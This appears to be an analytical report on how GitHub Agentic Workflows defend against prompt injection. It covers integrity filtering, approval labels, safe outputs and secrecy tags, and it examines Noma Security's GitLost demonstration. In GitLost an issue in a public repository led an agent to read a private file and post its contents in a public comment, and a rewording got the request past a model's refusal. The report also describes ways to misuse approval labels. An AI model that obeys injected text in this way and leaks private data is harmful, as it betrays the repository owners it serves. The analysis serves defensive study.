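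GitHub recommends a minimum level of merged or approved for agents that review or change code, and approved for those that respond to maintainers and trusted contributors. For sorting issues from the community, it suggests unapproved, which lets in contributors but excludes people with no history. However, most people who report a bug have never contributed code, so their reports have the level none and the agent would miss them. A developer who wants the agent to read every report has to set the minimum to none, which filters out only blocked users. GitHub advises that a person review the output of such workflows before anyone applies it.

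If the developer sets no minimum, a workflow in a public repository defaults to "approved", while a workflow in a private repository has no filter. Outsiders can't post in a private repository, but an agent running there may also have access to public ones. If a company has such an agent read issues from its public repository, the default lets it read strangers' text alongside the private code.

The filter also covers only content that comes through GitHub's own tools. A web page the agent opens has no integrity level, although a firewall restricts which sites the agent can reach. A smaller gap is in the steps that run before the agent starts. GitHub filters these steps by minimum level and repository, but not by the lists of blocked users or refusal labels, because the software reads those lists later. If an early step saved comments to a file for the agent, the file could include text that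 the gateway would have removed.

### Approving an outsider's contribution

Trusted-user lists and approval labels are both ways to endorse content. Adding a contractor to the list endorses everything the contractor will post in future. An approval label endorses only one item, so it exposes the agent to less content, but somebody has to read every item first.

Someone who reads an item only in a browser can miss an injection. Microsoft found one inside an HTML comment, which browsers don't display but which is in the raw file a model reads. A maintainer could see only a sensible bug report in such an issue and approve an instruction they had never seen.

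GitHub's rule, as documented, checks only whether the approval label is present. This suggests two ways to misuse it:

- An author could post a harmless issue, wait for a maintainer to label it and then edit the text. GitHub's documentation doesn't mention withdrawing the approval after an edit.
- An agent could apply the label itself. GitHub Next's examples include an agent that labels new issues and, separately, a policy that treats the label "triaged" as an approval. A developer who combined the two would let an injected instruction in one agent approve the attacker's text for all the others.

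Developers can prevent the second problem by reserving approval labels for people.

An optional feature lets maintainers approve items with emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from someone at the approved level raises an item to approved, while a thumbs-down or a "confused" face lowers it to none. If an item has both kinds, the disapproval takes precedence. This is quick, but people already use a thumbs-up to mean that they agree or have the same bug. With the feature on, a maintainer who reacts out of habit may change an item's level without realising it.

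### Limiting what the agent can do

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a system in which the agent can't write to GitHub directly. The agent proposes changes, such as a comment or a pull request, and the system stores them until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then checks them against the workflow's settings, where the developer chooses the permitted kinds of change and can cap their number, for example at three pull requests per run. The code also removes secrets such as passwords and access keys. Next, a separate model with no write access examines the proposed changes for leaks and malicious code. If it finds a problem, the workflow stops. Otherwise, another job with the necessary permissions makes the changes.

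Unlike a trusted-only condition, these limits are the same whether or not the agent has read anything from a stranger.

| Defence | When the check happens | Effect of a stranger's issue |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity filtering | When a tool returns content | The model never reads it |
| Trusted-only condition | When the model proposes a privileged action | The model reads it, and the engine blocks privileged actions |
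| Safe outputs | After the agent has finished | The model reads it and can still propose every permitted change |

Integrity filtering suits an agent that doesn't need to read outsiders' text, such as one that tidies code already in the main branch. It doesn't protect an agent that answers strangers, because the developer has to let their text through. That agent depends on limits on its actions, like safe outputs, which can stop it from deleting a branch or opening a hundred issues. Safe outputs are much weaker against a harmful sentence in a permitted comment, for the same reason that origin rules work poorly on message bodies.

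### The GitLost demonstration

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that it called GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the targeted workflow, which ran whenever someone assigned an issue to a person. The agent then read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

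Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and wrote it to look like a request from a sales executive. Among other things, it asked for the contents of a file in the public repository and of the file with the same name in a private one. The agent read both files and posted their contents in a public comment.

The researchers owned the private repository, and MCP Directory's excerpt shows that the file held little more than the repository's name, so GitLost was a demonstration on a test account and no real company lost data. It does show that the full attack worked on GitHub's live service. A stranger's text entered through an issue, and the agent used its own access to read private data and then posted that data in a comment it was permitted to make.

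The attack also needs a person or an automatic rule to assign the issue. The researchers assigned it themselves in their test. In a real project, a maintainer might assign it while sorting issues, without meaning to vouch for the text. GitHub checks roles and permissions before a workflow starts. If that check applies to the person who assigned the issue, a maintainer would pass the check even though a stranger wrote the request.

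Some of GitHub's protections had no effect because the workflow didn't violate them. The agent had read-only access and posted one comment, which the developer had allowed. The code that removes secrets searches for things like access keys, and an ordinary text file doesn't resemble one.

Noma got past the remaining protection by adding an ordinary linking word to the request. MCP Directory quotes Noma as saying that this caused the model "to reframe its output rather than refuse it". MCP Directory takes this to mean that the word got the request past the separate model that checks the output, but the quotation could equally describe the agent's own model, which is the one that would refuse a request. In both readings, the protection that failed relied on a language model's judgment, and the attacker could keep rewording the request until one version worked.

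### Whether integrity filtering was on

MCP Directory lists integrity filtering among the defences that were running when the attack succeeded. The evidence for this is incomplete. Noma's public repository contains both the workflow file that a developer writes and the longer file that GitHub's software generates from it. The developer's file sets no minimum integrity level. The generated file contains a filter, but its minimum level and list of repositories are placeholders that the system fills in when the workflow runs.

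According to GitHub's documentation, the setting would have defaulted to "approved" for a public repository, so the filter was probably on. Whether it had anything to remove depends on who posted the issue and how the text reached the model.

MCP Directory doesn't say how the account that posted the issue was related to the repository. If the account belonged to the owner or a collaborator, the issue would have had the level "approved" and the filter would have let it through. Noma would then have shown that the agent obeys such a request, but not that a stranger's issue gets past the filter.

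The filter works on the results of tool calls, but GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes another route for the issue that starts a workflow. The system takes the issue's text directly from the event, cleans it and passes it to the agent. Cleaning changes user mentions, HTML tags and links to unapproved sites, and shortens very long texts. A short question in plain English can therefore pass through unchanged. GitHub's description of this step doesn't mention integrity levels.

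| How the issue reached the model | Posted by an outsider | Posted by an owner or collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Through a GitHub tool | The filter removes it | The filter lets it through |
| Directly from the event | Unclear | The filter would let it through |

So the attack's success doesn't prove that integrity filtering failed, and it remains unclear whether the default setting would have stopped an attack by a stranger. A developer could test this by setting the minimum to approved, opening a harmless issue from an outside account, and checking whether the agent replies to the issue's contents.

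Even a working filter would have checked only half of the attack. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, so the private file would have passed at that setting no matter who requested it.

### Controls on the private file

The simplest protection would have been to prevent the agent from reading the private repository. The filter's second setting, `allowed-repos`, limits which repositories the agent can read. By default, it allows every repository that the agent's access token covers. Restricting it to public repositories, or to the one repository the workflow served, should have kept the private file away from the model in every case in the table.

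Access could also have been restricted through the token. The permissions in the workflow file covered only its own repository. As several programmers pointed out in comments on the test issue, the wider access came from a separate token that the researchers had created. They argued that this made GitLost a configuration mistake and not a flaw in GitHub. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also calls the workflow misconfigured. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and that some organisations probably do give their agents one token for everything for convenience. That seems likely, but nobody in the dispute says how many organisations do this.

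A rule about secrecy could have stopped the leak without removing the access. Integrity filtering is one part of a larger scheme called *decentralised information flow control*, which also labels data by where it may go. Let *S*(*a*) be the set of secrecy tags on the agent and *S*(*d*) the set on the place it wants to write to. The agent may write only if

*S*(*a*) ⊆ *S*(*d*).

The rule would stop an agent with access to a private repository from posting a public comment, because the agent has that repository's tag and the comment has no tags. GitHub's software attaches and tracks these tags but doesn't yet use them to block anything. GitHub Next says that integrity filtering therefore "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

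As GitHub Next describes the rule, an agent must already have a repository's tag before it can read from the repository. Enforcing this would stop an agent with access to a private repository from ever commenting in public, even if it had read nothing private. FIDES avoids this problem by adding labels as the agent reads. With that approach, the workflow in Noma's test could have kept answering ordinary public questions and would have been blocked from commenting only after it opened the private file.

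The whole-context rule would also have stopped the leak if posting a comment counted as a privileged action. But it would have blocked every other reply to an outsider, which the workflow was built to send.

A Hacker News commenter quoted by MCP Directory suggested that an agent should have no permissions that its user lacks. In this workflow, the policy engine would look up who wrote the issue and let the agent read only what that person could read. A stranger would get answers from public files, and an employee could ask about private ones, although the engine would still have to keep those answers out of a public thread. If several people had written in the thread, the agent could use only the permissions they all shared. This rule treats the case as a confused deputy problem and fits attribute-based access control well, because the author's identity becomes an attribute of the request.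 The rule wouldn't stop an injection from making the agent post something false.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports Noma's advice, which includes giving agents only the permissions they need, restricting what they can post in public and cleaning users' text before the model reads it. The first two measures would have helped here, but cleaning is less promising because the request contained nothing a program could recognise as harmful.

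### GitHub's response and the missing field data

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not answer questions from The Register and had not added a documentation note Noma had proposed about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not released a code change when MCP Directory published its account. Callahan (2026) writes in *GitLost* that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable arrangement, but does not quote the new text. The accounts may differ because they describe different dates, but they agree that GitHub issued no formal security notice.

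If GitHub sees the problem as one of configuration, that view is reasonable for the token. It is harder to defend for the public comment, because GitHub's engineers had already identified the missing secrecy rule and built the tracking it needs. Until GitHub enforces that rule, each developer has to configure the repository settings correctly, and `allowed-repos` defaults to its widest setting.

No one yet knows how well integrity filtering works in ordinary use. GitHub Next explains the design and encourages maintainers to look at what the filter removes, but gives no figures for attacks stopped or useful contributions lost. The gateway's log alone can't show how many attacks were stopped, because it records only that a comment was below the minimum level, and most such comments will be honest questions and bug reports. To estimate that number, GitHub would have to give the removed items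 to a copy of the agent with no real access and see what it tried to do.

Incident reports can't fill the gap because they cover only cases that somebody chose to investigate and publish. Noma had a reason to look for a failure and announce it. A project would probably never notice that its filter had removed an injection, and it might not notice that it had lost data through a plausible-looking comment unless somebody checked which repositories the agent had read. MCP Directory recommends an automatic alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that triggered it. This alert would have caught GitLost, and developers can set it up without waiting for GitHub.
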